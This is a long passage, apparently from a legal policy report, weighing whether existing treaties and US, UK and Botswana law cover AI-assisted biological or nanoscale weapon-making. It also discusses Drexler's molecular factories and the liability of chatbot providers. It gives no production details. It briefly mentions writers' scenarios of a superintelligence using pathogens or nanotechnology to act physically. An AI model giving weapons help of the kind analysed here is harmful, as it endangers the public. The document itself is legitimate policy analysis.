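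Medical researchers are developing nanoscale carriers that take cancer drugs to a tumour, and somebody could in principle use a similar carrier for a poison. But the carrier would not be a weapon without something harmful to carry. A person who wanted it to carry a biological agent would face all the usual obstacles to making a biological weapon, and would also have to build the carrier. The trials on biological weapons are relevant to making the agent, but none of them tested building the carrier.

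The hypothetical machines would come from atomically precise manufacturing. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, looked into this technology in about 2015 and thought it would make new weapons much easier to develop and cheap to produce in large numbers. One of its main worries was new types of drone. Such a drone would be an ordinary weapon made by a new method, so a law against nanoscale weapons would probably not cover it.

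Old forecasts are hard to check when they don't separate these meanings. The social scientist Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra told UPI (2005) that there was a "very good possibility" of weapons based on recent nanotechnology within about ten years. A bullet improved with nanotechnology would make that forecast correct, even if no one were close to building a tiny attacking machine. Article 36 (2017), a British group that works on weapons law, was still urging governments to monitor "potential military uses" of nanomaterials.

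### Whether anyone could build the machines

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, argued in 1981 that people could learn to design proteins and use them to build molecular machines, which could then build better ones. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* analysed the physics of the mature technology, in which machines would position reactive molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre so that they bonded only as intended. Small parts travel short distances, so each machine could work very fast, and vast numbers working side by side could make large objects.

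Supporters point out that living cells already do something similar. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) gives the example of ribosomes, which assemble proteins by following instructions in RNA. This proves that molecular machines can build molecules, but not that people could build a factory that makes finished products from much harder materials.

According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler calculated that such factories could double their own capacity in less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, which is time for 8.64 doublings:

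2^8.64 ≈ 400

One kilogram of equipment could therefore become about 400 kilograms in a day and 160 tonnes in two days, if raw materials and energy were supplied fast enough. Anyone who accepts these figures has good reason to worry about weapons, but nobody has built such a factory, even a slow one.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, became Drexler's best-known critic. He objected that a machine placing single atoms would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the neighbouring atoms at once, and that these would not fit. The atoms would also stick to the fingers. Drexler answers that his machines would guide larger molecules into position and let ordinary chemistry form the bonds, rather than pick up loose atoms. His reply addresses the problem of the fingers, but not whether real machines could do this reliably billions of times. None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed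 suggested that the two men's published exchange had settled the question.

In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's proposal at the request of Congress. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations but did not think they could reliably predict what future factories could do. The committee thought nobody could yet predict the factories' speed, error rates or energy efficiency, and it recommended funding experiments. Drexler calls this recommendation favourable. It did support research, but the committee wanted experiments because it could not tell whether the technology would work.

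Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed research. But its report covered the subject in only two pages, which seem to address Drexler's earlier idea of a tiny assembler that could build almost anything.

Open Philanthropy interviewed five specialists, including Drexler, and most found some form of the technology plausible in principle. The physicist Philip Moriarty thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who ran a small research group on the subject, thought a dangerous form might be possible within a decade if people agreed on a method and invested heavily. The other three expected it to take longer. More than ten years have passed without that investment, so the forecast remains untested.

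The newer evidence is mostly about useful products that fall far short of a factory. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes the field as still in its early stages and largely confined to specialised uses. Researchers can fold DNA into boxes, gears and rotors, and can arrange atoms on silicon to make parts of circuits. The main barrier is scaling up, because larger structures have more places where something can go wrong. A single batch can contain a trillion copies of a folded DNA structure, but by a rough calculation these would weigh about eight millionths of a gram. Drexler's factory would assemble a one-kilogram object, more than 100 million times as heavy, in under three hours.

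### What AI protein design changes

Drexler believes AI has removed the obstacle that held up his 1981 plan. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that designing proteins was remarkably difficult for 40 years, until tools such as AlphaFold made it much easier. The tools do work, and their success weakens one of the older reasons for thinking his machines would never be built.

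But protein design is only the start of Drexler's path. He accepts that the chain of developments "remains long", since engineers would have to combine proteins into working systems and then develop several more generations of materials and devices. Richard Jones, a physicist whom Open Philanthropy interviewed, also preferred to start with soft biological materials but doubted that they would lead to the hard machines Drexler has in mind, and AI protein design does not resolve that doubt.

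Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck at the later stages too, and AI to determine the pace of progress. If he is right, better AI could shorten the whole path. But this is a forecast about a technology. Nobody has measured uplift by comparing what people achieve with and without AI at any stage of the path, and Drexler's article does not discuss weapons. He also tells readers they can largely set these prospects aside when thinking about AI policy, because more ordinary advances in robotics and automated research have similar implications.

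The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a sudden jump in dangerous abilities was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless there was a secret project. If they were right, legislators would have time to act. But the interviews took place before AI could do much scientific research, so there might now be less warning than they expected.

### Superintelligence and the Oxford survey

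Writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, often mention engineered pathogens and nanotechnology together. An AI that exists only as software would need some way to act on the physical world, and both technologies seem to offer great physical power to whoever has the right design. Both could also start small and multiply. The idea is older than today's AI. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper from the late 1990s, Mark Gubrud treated advanced AI and molecular manufacturing as joint threats to peace, though he acknowledged that "no one is even close" to building the necessary machines.

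Umbrello and Baum similarly compare atomically precise manufacturing to biotechnology in the case of human attackers, because either might let a small group cause enormous harm with equipment that is easy to hide. They also think better sensors and faster vaccine development could offset some of this danger, and that few people want to cause destruction on a global scale.

Critics reply that the comparison makes nanotechnology seem more real than it is. Pathogens exist and have killed millions of people, while the machines have only been proposed. Shvydun and colleagues complain that writers jump to the most extreme outcomes and skip the intermediate steps and physical limits. Defenders answer that a superintelligence could get through those steps much faster than people can. It might, but the National Research Council's doubts were about quantities that nobody could calculate reliably, and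 even a brilliant designer may need experiments to measure them. A criminal offence aimed at people doesn't depend on who is right about this. What a person could do with current AI systems is more relevant, and there is no evidence that they could build such a machine.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, asked people at a conference on global catastrophes to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate was a 5% chance that molecular nanotechnology weapons would cause human extinction and a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would, a striking result given that nobody could make the nanotechnology weapons. The survey was informal, and the attendees probably took these dangers more seriously than most people do. Many were also judging fields outside their own, and nobody had a record of successful predictions about human extinction.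 The survey is a reasonable source on what one group believed in 2008, but it is no guide to the risk today, though it is sometimes cited as if it had measured that risk.

### What the weapons treaties cover

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". It also bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm "through its chemical action on life processes", unless it is for a permitted purpose. It also covers devices specifically designed to release such chemicals to cause harm. Neither treaty sets a minimum size, so a nanoscale carrier made to deliver a banned poison or germ is already illegal under them, as *A Tiny Problem with Huge Implications*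 (Wallach, 2009) concludes.

Wallach, an American judge, spends most of the article on a harder case, a tiny machine that injures the body mechanically but with the same result as a banned chemical. A government might claim that the machine has no "chemical action" and so is not a chemical weapon. Wallach thinks it "highly likely" that the treaties cover it anyway. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which both later treaties incorporate, bans the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The machine would also have to act through chemical or biological processes once inside the body, and international law requires states to interpret treaties in good faith.

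The weakest part of this argument is that the Geneva Protocol bans using weapons in war but not making or keeping them, which a legislator would also want to stop. Wallach relies on the other two points to extend the ban to making and keeping them. Several specialists told Wallach that, for the foreseeable future, only an engineered virus could behave like the imagined machine. If they are right, the Biological Weapons Convention covers the only version anyone might make.

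Other writers see larger gaps. Robert Pinson, whose 2004 article Wallach discusses, wanted a new treaty and argued that exceptions in the Chemical Weapons Convention might allow nanotechnology in conventional weapons. Nasu and Faunce think that treaties on specific weapons are too narrow to cover nano-weapons as a whole, and that the general rule against unnecessary suffering is too vague to ban any particular one. Much of this disagreement comes from their wider definition of nano-weapons, which includes ordinary arms that the two treaties were never meant to cover.

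Foresight Institute's *Nanoweapons = chemical weapons?* suggests that classifying the machines as chemical weapons would have a practical advantage, because the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspection system and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. Altmann's *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005) recommends strengthening both treaties and, in the long term, adding intrusive inspections and international criminal law. Wallach considers a new treaty a waste of effort but would accept a few clarifying words, such as "or their equivalents including any analogous devices".

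Those words might matter more in a criminal statute than in a treaty. Wallach's analysis concerns the duties of states, and an appeal to good faith works best against a government trying to evade its promises. Criminal courts tend to read unclear offences narrowly, because people should be able to know in advance what counts as a crime. A defendant could therefore benefit from an ambiguity that would not excuse a state.

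### Size, effect or self-replication

A statute could define nanoscale weapons by their size, by the harm they do or by their ability to copy themselves. The table applies simple versions of these tests to real and imagined objects. An object meets the effect test if somebody made it to harm people and the harm depends on its nanoscale structure.

| Object | 100 nanometres or smaller | Effect test | Copies itself |
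|---|---|---|---|
| Fatty particle in an mRNA vaccine | Usually | No | No |
| Carrier made to deliver a poison | Usually | Yes | No |
| Virus prepared for hostile use | Often | Yes | Yes, inside a host |
| Hypothetical machine that injures people but cannot copy itself | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical factory that makes more factories | No | No | Yes |
| Drone from such a factory | No | No | No |

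Size is easy to measure, but a rule based on size would cover medicines as well as weapons, and people can design around a fixed limit. In 1868, governments agreed to ban explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Nasu and Faunce note that this figure was more or less arbitrary and reflected the gap at the time between artillery shells and rifle ammunition. Armies later developed lighter explosive projectiles, and states came to accept their use except against people. Altmann proposes banning mobile systems smaller than 0.2 to 0.5 metres, with few exceptions, to prevent an arms race in miniature robots. Even the lower figure is two million times 100 nanometres, so his rule would mostly affect devices that people can see and hold.

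The "grey goo" scenario is frightening because its tiny machines replicate themselves, consuming the living world to do so. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler says this could not happen by accident, because somebody would have to design the machines for it, and both he and Phoenix consider other dangers more likely. A definition of nanoscale weapons based on self-replication would miss factory-made weapons that don't copy themselves, and it would cover every living cell unless it also required a hostile purpose.

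A definition based on effect can cover weapons that its drafters never imagined. A 1980 protocol bans weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays can't detect in the body, whatever the fragments are made of. Nasu and Faunce apply it to Dense Inert Metal Explosive, an American munition designed to limit its blast to a small area, whose metal particles may be nanoscale on impact. They think the protocol's purpose supports a ban, but admit that a literal reader could object that X-rays might still detect the particles. Such a definition therefore needs precise wording about the harm. It must also require a hostile purpose, so that it does not cover industrial dust or a medicine with bad side effects.

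With those two elements, a statute hardly needs to mention nanotechnology. It could cover any device made to harm people by acting inside the body as a poison or disease does, whatever its size or mechanism. Legislators would not have to decide whether Drexler or Smalley was right, and the wording would do little harm if nobody ever builds such a machine.

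## Checking what existing law already punishes

In the United States and Britain, a person who makes or acquires a biological weapon can go to prison for life, whether they learned how from a chatbot, a book or a colleague. The law is less complete for earlier stages, when someone has only asked questions or made a plan. It is also unclear how far the law applies to the company that supplied the AI.

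### What the treaties require

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 26 March 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and Article III forbids helping anyone else get them. These duties fall on governments, so a prosecutor cannot charge a person with breaking the treaty.

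Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each state to "prohibit and prevent" the acts listed in Article I on its territory and anywhere else under its control. According to UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, the necessary measures depend on each state's circumstances and legal system. The treaty does not prescribe the wording of the crime, its mental element or the sentence. Article IV doesn't mention transfers, but a later conference of member states asked them all to outlaw everything the treaty forbids, including transfers.

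UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws that prohibit individuals and groups acting without a state's authority from making, acquiring, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing. A country that punishes only finished weapons therefore already fails to meet its obligations, regardless of what AI can do.

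Neither text mentions AI. In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) want the Convention's definition of a weapon to include "digital systems" and "computer code" that enable someone to produce an agent for hostile purposes. One of their examples is a cyberattack that causes a laboratory to make something harmful. But they accept that the product would be a biological weapon, which the Convention already bans however it is made. Their proposal would matter more for code that nobody has yet used to make anything.

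They also want the definition to cover microbes that damage materials and infrastructure. American criminal law already counts organisms that can spoil equipment or "material of any kind" as biological agents, so a country can close this gap without a new treaty.

The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, applies to individuals. In 2017 its members added the war crime of "employing" weapons that use biological agents or toxins, but left each state to decide whether to ratify the amendment. *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2017), an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, gives 2 April 2020 as the date it came into force and counts 30 parties. The amendment relates to armed conflict, as the American Society of International Law notes. It would not cover a terrorist attack in peacetime, or a person who made a weapon and never used it. Most people who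 misuse a chatbot would therefore have to face charges under national law.

### The American weapons offences

The main American statute, Section 175 of Title 18, contains two offences. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, sets a maximum of life imprisonment for the more serious one. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant:

- developed, produced, stockpiled, transferred, acquired, retained or possessed something;
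- did so with a biological agent, a toxin or a delivery system;
- acted knowingly;
- did so "for use as a weapon".

The last element is easier to prove than it sounds, because the statute defines it to include any purpose other than protection, peaceful use or genuine research. The prosecutor does not have to identify a target. Congress added attempts, threats and conspiracies in 1996, with the same maximum sentence. The law also applies abroad if an American commits the offence or is its victim.

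Congress created the second offence in 2001. It punishes anyone who knowingly has a biological agent, a toxin or a delivery system when no peaceful purpose could reasonably explain, in that situation, the kind or the amount they have. The maximum sentence is 10 years. For this offence, the prosecutor doesn't need to prove that the person planned to use the material as a weapon.

Section 175 also punishes anyone who knowingly assists "a foreign state or any organization" to do these things. That clause does not mention assisting an individual, but other laws cover most such help. A helper who intends the crime to succeed can be guilty of aiding and abetting it. Section 2339A of the same title covers people who provide material support, including training and expert advice, knowing or intending that someone will use it to prepare a Section 175 offence. Helping a foreign terrorist group's programme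 for weapons of mass destruction can bring up to 20 years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2010) covers the attack itself, as well as threats, attempts and conspiracies to carry one out.

Separate rules cover select agents, the organisms and toxins on an official list that laboratories must register to hold. Unregistered possession carries up to five years in prison under Section 175b. "Restricted persons", such as people with serious criminal convictions, may not possess these agents at all. Prosecutors can check registration in official records, which they cannot do for a person's purpose. However, a newly designed organism might not be on the list, whereas Section 175 is not limited to listed agents.

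Laws that rely on lists can also fail because of an outdated cross-reference. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed a charge under Section 175b because the statute pointed to a regulation that no longer contained the list (emptywheel's *In Dismissing Ricin Charge Against White Supremacist, Judge Throws Enforcement of Bioterrorism*, 2018, a post on a national security blog). Congress corrected the reference in 2019.

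Prosecutors use these offences regularly. Phillips (2026), in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, reports an October 2026 indictment that combines a Section 175 charge with one for possession by a restricted person. Prosecutors can also charge an attempt. The Justice Department's *New York Man Indicted For Attempting to Acquire Deadly Toxin, Ricin* describes an earlier defendant prosecuted for trying to obtain a toxin. Courthouse News reports that a jury in another Ohio case convicted a man of possessing a toxin for use as a weapon, and that an appeals court upheld the verdict even though he had planned to use the toxin for suicide.

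Prosecutors can also choose a charge that is simpler to prove. The Justice Department's *Vienna man pleads guilty to illegally possessing ricin* describes a man who searched for instructions on his work computer, made the toxin, and pleaded guilty to possession by an unregistered person. HSToday's *Chinese Nationals Charged With Smuggling a ‘Dangerous Biological Pathogen’ Into the U.S.* lists conspiracy, smuggling, false statements and visa fraud as the initial charges against two Chinese nationals who allegedly brought a plant pathogen into the country. None of these charges depended on where the defendants got their information, so the Vienna man could have pleaded guilty to the same crime if he had used a chatbot instead of a search engine.

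### Teaching and sharing weapons information

Another American law deals with information itself. Under Section 842(p), which the U.S. Code's *Unlawful Acts* reproduces, it is a crime to teach someone to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about it, in either of two situations:

- the teacher intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence;
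- the teacher knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

Weapons of mass destruction include biological weapons. The law applies to "any person". The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* reads this as any individual or non-governmental legal entity, so the law can apply to a company.

Congress passed the law in 1999, after free speech concerns had helped delay it. The Justice Department had advised limiting the crime to people with one of these two states of mind, which would exclude an author who merely suspects that some reader might do harm.

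The most important court decision so far is the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur* (2025). Arthur ran a business that taught armed self-defence. An FBI informant posing as a customer said that federal agents had visited his house and would probably return, and he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching him how to use explosives against them. Arthur was sentenced to 20 years in prison for the teaching and 25 years in total.

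Arthur argued that the "knowledge" half of the statute restricts so much lawful speech that it is invalid for everyone. Two of the three judges disagreed. They reasoned that teaching a known would-be killer to make a bomb is much like handing over the bomb, and that the constitution does not protect such speech. They read the offence narrowly, requiring the teacher to know, at the time of the teaching, what a particular recipient intends. An author who sends a book to ten people and later learns that one of them plans an attack has not committed this crime.

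Judge Gregory dissented. He pointed out that the law covers information relating even "in part" to making an explosive, which might include a physics lecture. He also thought knowledge was too easy to prove, because courts can infer it from deliberate ignorance. A cautious professor or publisher might then stay silent whenever a listener seemed suspicious. The majority answered that this was apparently one of the first prosecutions under this half of the law in 26 years, which suggests knowledge is not so easy to prove. But prosecutions would also be rare if prosecutors seldom looked for such cases. Arthur's lawyer said he would ask the full court to review the decision, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Upholds 25-Year Sentence For Bomb Instruction*.

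Prosecutors have also applied the law to online publication. MCAC's *Sweet Springs, Missouri Man Charged with Manufacturing Explosives* describes charges against a man who allegedly posted videos of himself making explosive materials.

For AI, the main limitation of Section 842(p) is that it punishes only the person who teaches, so it does not cover someone who asks a chatbot for weapons information. The law also requires a planned crime of violence, so it may not cover giving information to someone who wants to make a weapon and keep it. Section 2339A fits that case better, at least when the helper is human.

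### Britain and Botswana

Britain's *Biological Weapons Act 1974* makes it a crime for anyone to do what Article I of the Convention forbids states to do. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, even for possession without proof of a hostile plan, for which the American maximum would be 10 years. The Act applies to British people and companies abroad. In England and Wales, the Attorney General must consent to a prosecution, which gives some protection against charges based on a misunderstanding of legitimate work.

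Since 2001 the Act has also covered transfers. A supplier commits the offence if the agent is likely to be used for non-peaceful purposes and the supplier "knows or has reason to believe" this. Reason to believe is easier to prove than knowledge, because it covers a supplier who ignored obvious warning signs. The offence applies only to transfers of agents and toxins, not to information about them. If a company commits an offence under the Act, a director whose negligence contributed to it is also guilty.

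British terrorism law applies earlier. Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 punishes any conduct in preparation for an act of terrorism if the person intends to commit the act or help someone else commit it. The maximum sentence is life in prison. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 sets a maximum of 15 years for collecting, recording or possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or viewing it online. The prosecutor does not have to prove a terrorist purpose, but the defendant can offer a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 2009 that the information must by its nature call for an explanation, so an ordinary textbook would not be enough.

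The preparation offence covers only acts of terrorism, which British law defines by motive. The act must be intended to influence a government or an international organisation, or to intimidate the public, and must also be intended to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. A person who wants to kill many people out of a private grudge may fall outside the definition.

Botswana relies more on licences. Botswana Laws' *Biological and Toxin Weapons (Prohibition)* forbids people to develop, possess, import, transfer or use controlled agents and toxins without a licence, or to act as a broker for them. Officials decide which agents to list by considering how harmful and contagious they are and whether treatments exist. A licensing offence lets a prosecutor avoid arguments about purpose, but like the American select-agent rules, it cannot cover an agent until officials have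 listed it.

### Three hypothetical users

Suppose three people each use a chatbot alone. The first asks technical questions without giving a purpose and obtains no materials. The second states an intention to kill many people and works out a plan, but also obtains no materials. The third has the same intention and obtains a biological agent, or tries to.

| User | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
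| Only asks questions | Probably no crime | Possibly a crime under Section 58, if the information is useful to terrorists and the user has no reasonable excuse |
| Plans with stated intent | Uncertain: planning alone is often too little for an attempt | A crime under Section 5 if the aim is terrorist; otherwise often no crime yet |
| Obtains an agent, or tries to | Up to life | Up to life |

In the United States, a user who only asks questions has not developed or possessed an agent, and asking out of curiosity is not an attempt. The questions may be useful evidence if the person does something later. In Britain, the outcome depends on the answers. Someone who saves detailed weapons instructions may have made a record they will have to explain. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answer counts as a "document or record" while it is only on the screen, because Parliament wrote the words about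 viewing material online in 2019, with existing web pages in mind. A student who asks how vaccines work commits no offence in either country.

**The user who plans.** American law on attempts requires intent to commit the crime and a "substantial step" towards it. Courts usually treat thinking, talking and general research as preparation, which does not qualify as a substantial step. A detailed plan might count in an extreme case, but a careful prosecutor would probably want the person to have done something outside the conversation with the AI.

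The other preparatory offences don't fit well either. Conspiracy requires an agreement between people, and a chatbot is not a person. Section 175 covers threats, and the Justice Department's *Allen Charged In Seven-Count Federal Indictment* shows that prosecutors will charge a threat by itself. But unlike a message to a victim, words typed privately to a chatbot are not obviously a threat to anyone.

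In Britain, the same plan could bring a life sentence if its purpose was terrorist. If the motive was a private grudge, the prosecutor would have to prove an ordinary attempt. English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" for that, and writing a plan would seldom be enough.

The United States and Botswana both severely punish a user who obtains a biological agent, and a failed effort to obtain one can be an attempt. American prosecutors can choose from several charges, including unregistered possession if the agent is listed. In Botswana, possessing a listed agent without a licence would be illegal whatever the purpose. The case is harder if the person has bought only ordinary laboratory supplies. These are not biological agents, so the prosecutor must connect them to an intention to make a weapon. A conversation with a chatbot could be evidence of that intention, so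 AI may sometimes make existing crimes easier to prove.

### The gaps that remain

The clearest gap concerns someone who plans alone. Two Americans who agree to make a biological weapon can face life imprisonment for the agreement itself. An American who makes the same plan with a chatbot may commit no crime until taking a substantial step toward carrying it out, even though the chatbot might contribute more technical knowledge than a human partner could.

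One reasonable defence of this difference is that the law punishes conspiracies early partly because people in a group encourage one another and find it harder to back out, whereas someone planning alone can stop. A chatbot also cannot collect a parcel or work at a bench. But legislators adopted these rules when a person who lacked expertise usually had to recruit somebody who had it, which created a conspiracy and a possible witness. If AI removes the need to recruit, the police may lose the chance to intervene that conspiracy law gave them. Britain has closed this gap for terrorists, but not for other people who plan mass killings.

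Another gap concerns the company that supplies the AI. If a user announces a plan for mass murder and a human teacher provides real help, the teacher could be guilty under Section 842(p). A chatbot that gives the same help cannot be guilty, and a company generally knows only what its employees know. If no employee saw the conversation until the next day, nobody at the company knew the user's intention when the chatbot answered, which would probably defeat a charge against the company on the Fourth Circuit's reasoning. The case would be much stronger if the chatbot answered again after employees had read a warning about the user and left the account open. A company that deliberately avoided reading its own warnings would also be at some risk, for the reason that troubled Judge Gregory.

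Open-weight developers are even harder to prosecute, because they never see what users ask and so do not know what any particular user intends. A prosecutor would have to show that they wanted someone to use the model for violence. Britain's "reason to believe" standard would not help, because a model is not a biological agent.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has begun to test how far existing law reaches. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that he expanded an investigation of OpenAI to look at possible criminal charges. *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reports that he has also proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots "engage in crimes". The proposal suggests that he does not think present law is enough, though he may have other political reasons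 for making it.

The law is also uncertain about designs that exist only on a computer. A file describing a harmful organism is not a biological agent. Someone who creates one in order to make a weapon might be "developing" an agent, a word that both the American and British statutes use, but a court could decide that development requires something physical. Prosecutors could avoid that argument by charging an attempt, if the person had gone far enough. A designer with no hostile purpose commits no weapons offence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the July 2026 American research policy on high-risk biology does not prohibit purely computational work unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, takes part. Most biological modelling is therefore unrestricted, but one person could also give another a dangerous design without either breaking a rule, provided neither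 intends or knows of any harmful use.

These offences mostly don't cover carelessness either. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has no single biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the select-agent programme. A researcher who follows bad advice from a chatbot or a colleague and accidentally releases an unlisted organism may have broken a funding condition or a workplace rule, and victims might sue. But Section 175 would not normally apply if the work had a genuine peaceful purpose.

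British ministers are considering new biological weapons legislation, according to *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, an August 2026 Bloomberg report in The Star. One option is to require screening of orders for custom-made DNA, but this would not settle any of the questions about planning, suppliers or digital designs.

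## Deciding whether AI-assisted weapon-making needs its own crime

The best reason for a new offence is that existing law does not fully cover someone who plans a biological attack alone. This is a weaker reason for an offence that mentions AI, because the same gap exists for someone who plans alone with textbooks. The case for an offence covering nanoscale weapons is weaker still, because nobody can yet build the most feared kinds.

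### What sets biological weapons apart

People also misuse AI for fraud, blackmail and hacking. Five features of biological weapons might justify treating them differently. The harm can be enormous and spread by itself, the materials take up little space, investigators may struggle to find the attacker, nobody can recall an organism after its release, and almost every country has accepted a ban on them. Other weapons share some of these features.

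| | Biological | Nuclear | Chemical | Cyber | Hypothetical nanoscale machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Potentially mass; some agents spread by themselves | Mass, but does not reproduce | Depends on the amount released | Can spread by itself; mostly hits data and services | Potentially mass; might copy themselves |
| **Materials** | Small amounts can be enough | Rare materials and large plants | Large amounts for mass harm | Almost none | Unknown |
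| **Finding the attacker** | Often slow | Easier, since few states can make the materials | Varies | Often slow and disputed | Unknown |
| **Remedy after release** | Vaccines, treatment and isolation, often late | None for the blast | Some antidotes; decontamination | Repairs and backups | Unknown |
| **Legal position** | Near-universal ban | Most states have renounced them; nine have them | Near-universal ban | No general ban | No specific ban; existing treaties cover some versions |

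Chemical weapons are the closest legal comparison, but their harm stays near the place of release. The Aum Shinrikyo cult, whose attempts at biological attacks failed, killed more than a dozen people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but the poison could not spread to other cities. NotPetya, malicious software that Russia's military released in 2017, spread through companies around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion. Engineers could, however, wipe the infected machines and restore their backups. Attack software also has many lawful users, since companies pay people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses.

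Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that biological risks increasingly resemble a mix of nuclear and cyber risks, though they remain distinct from both. The comparison makes sense if the worst consequences are on a nuclear scale and the knowledge spreads almost as easily as software.

Not every biological weapon has all five features. Toxins do not reproduce, and many disease-causing organisms rarely spread from person to person. Ricin, the subject of some American prosecutions, is a toxin, so it cannot cause the self-spreading harm that makes biology exceptional. Some remedy is also possible after release. Vaccines against COVID-19 arrived within a year, though the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years.

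There is better evidence that attackers are hard to find. The FBI took almost seven years to conclude that one government scientist had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and he died before prosecutors could charge him. Investigators must first work out whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, a question that would hardly arise after a nuclear explosion. Punishment after a biological attack is therefore uncertain, so a law that lets the police act beforehand is more valuable.

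The near-universal ban means nobody has a lawful interest in making the weapon. But many people have good reasons to ask the questions a weapon-maker would ask, or to order the same supplies. A law against making the weapon, or against planning to make it with a proven intention to harm, would therefore affect little lawful activity, but a law against seeking the information could affect a great deal. Much of the argument over a new offence is about how early the police should be able to intervene, because earlier intervention affects more innocent people.

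### Capability multiplied by intent

Supporters of a new crime often reason that AI will make more people capable of an attack, and that a few of them will want to carry one out. In its simplest form, the sum is:

people who could and would attack = capable people × share with intent

The table starts from the estimate of 30,000 capable people that Peppin and colleagues cited. The other figures are invented.

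| Capable people | If 1 in 1,000,000 has the intent | If 1 in 30,000 has the intent |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (before uplift) | 0.03 | 1 |
| 60,000 (AI doubles the number) | 0.06 | 2 |
| 300,000 (AI multiplies it by ten) | 0.3 | 10 |

Of these inputs, the evidence best supports an increase in knowledge, since AI clearly helps untrained people answer technical questions. The evidence does not show how many more people become capable. The Active Site trial could not rule out either a doubling or a fall in novices' success rate, so a doubling of the capable group is possible but unproven. No trial supports the tenfold figure.

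The share with intent is a guess. If the anthrax letters count as one attack by a member of that group in 25 years, that suggests a share of 1 in 30,000 over the period. But with a single event, the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 5,400 to 1 in 1.2 million. Both columns of the table fit within that range, though their results differ more than thirtyfold.

The calculation also assumes that newly capable people are no more likely to want an attack than those already capable. That may be too optimistic, because newcomers might lack the colleagues and careers that restrain trained biologists. If AI added 30,000 capable people and 1 in 100,000 of them had the intent, they would add 0.3 to the original 0.03, ten times the risk from the first group.

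A law can reduce the risk by deterring would-be attackers or stopping them in time. If AI multiplies the number of capable people by *k*, the law must stop a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of would-be attackers to return the risk to its earlier level. That is half of them if the number doubles and 90% if it grows tenfold. Expecting a criminal offence to stop nine in ten determined attackers is unrealistic, so a legislator who believes AI greatly increases the number of capable people should want much more than a new crime.

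A law that stopped far fewer could still be worthwhile. Suppose that the capable group doubles, that each person with the intent has a 1% chance of killing a million people, and that a new offence stops one in ten of them. The offence would prevent an expected 60 deaths with the lower share and 2,000 with the higher one. If it also caused 500 deaths by slowing medical research, it would do more harm than good with the lower share but not with the higher one. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth, but legislators can limit the harm to research by drafting the offence narrowly. A narrow offence would be justified under a wide range of guesses about intent, whereas the case for a broad one depends on the guess.

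Nobody can currently build self-copying nanoscale machines, so AI would first have to help somebody invent a method that works.

### Duplicating the crimes that already exist

Opponents of a new offence point out that making a biological weapon already carries a life sentence in the United States and Britain. They are right about a person who has made or obtained one, because an additional charge of doing it with AI would cover the same conduct without lengthening the sentence.

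The objection does not settle the case of the lone planner, whom American police may be unable to arrest until he takes a substantial step. Waiting is reasonable if they know where he is and can watch what he buys, but it is much riskier if the next step is an ordinary purchase that nobody notices. Police face the same choice with someone planning a shooting, but a mistake with a disease could kill far more people, and isolating the first patients might not contain it.

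Earlier arrest has a drawback, however, because planning is close to thinking, and many people who describe violence in private never commit any. Some are writing fiction, and some are ill and need treatment more than prosecution. Criminal law normally leaves people time to change their minds. Britain's offence of preparing for terrorism shows that a legislature can shorten that time and still require proof of intent. Extending a similar rule to mass killing by disease, whatever the motive, would close a gap in the law and is the most convincing use for a new crime.

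### Whether the tool should matter

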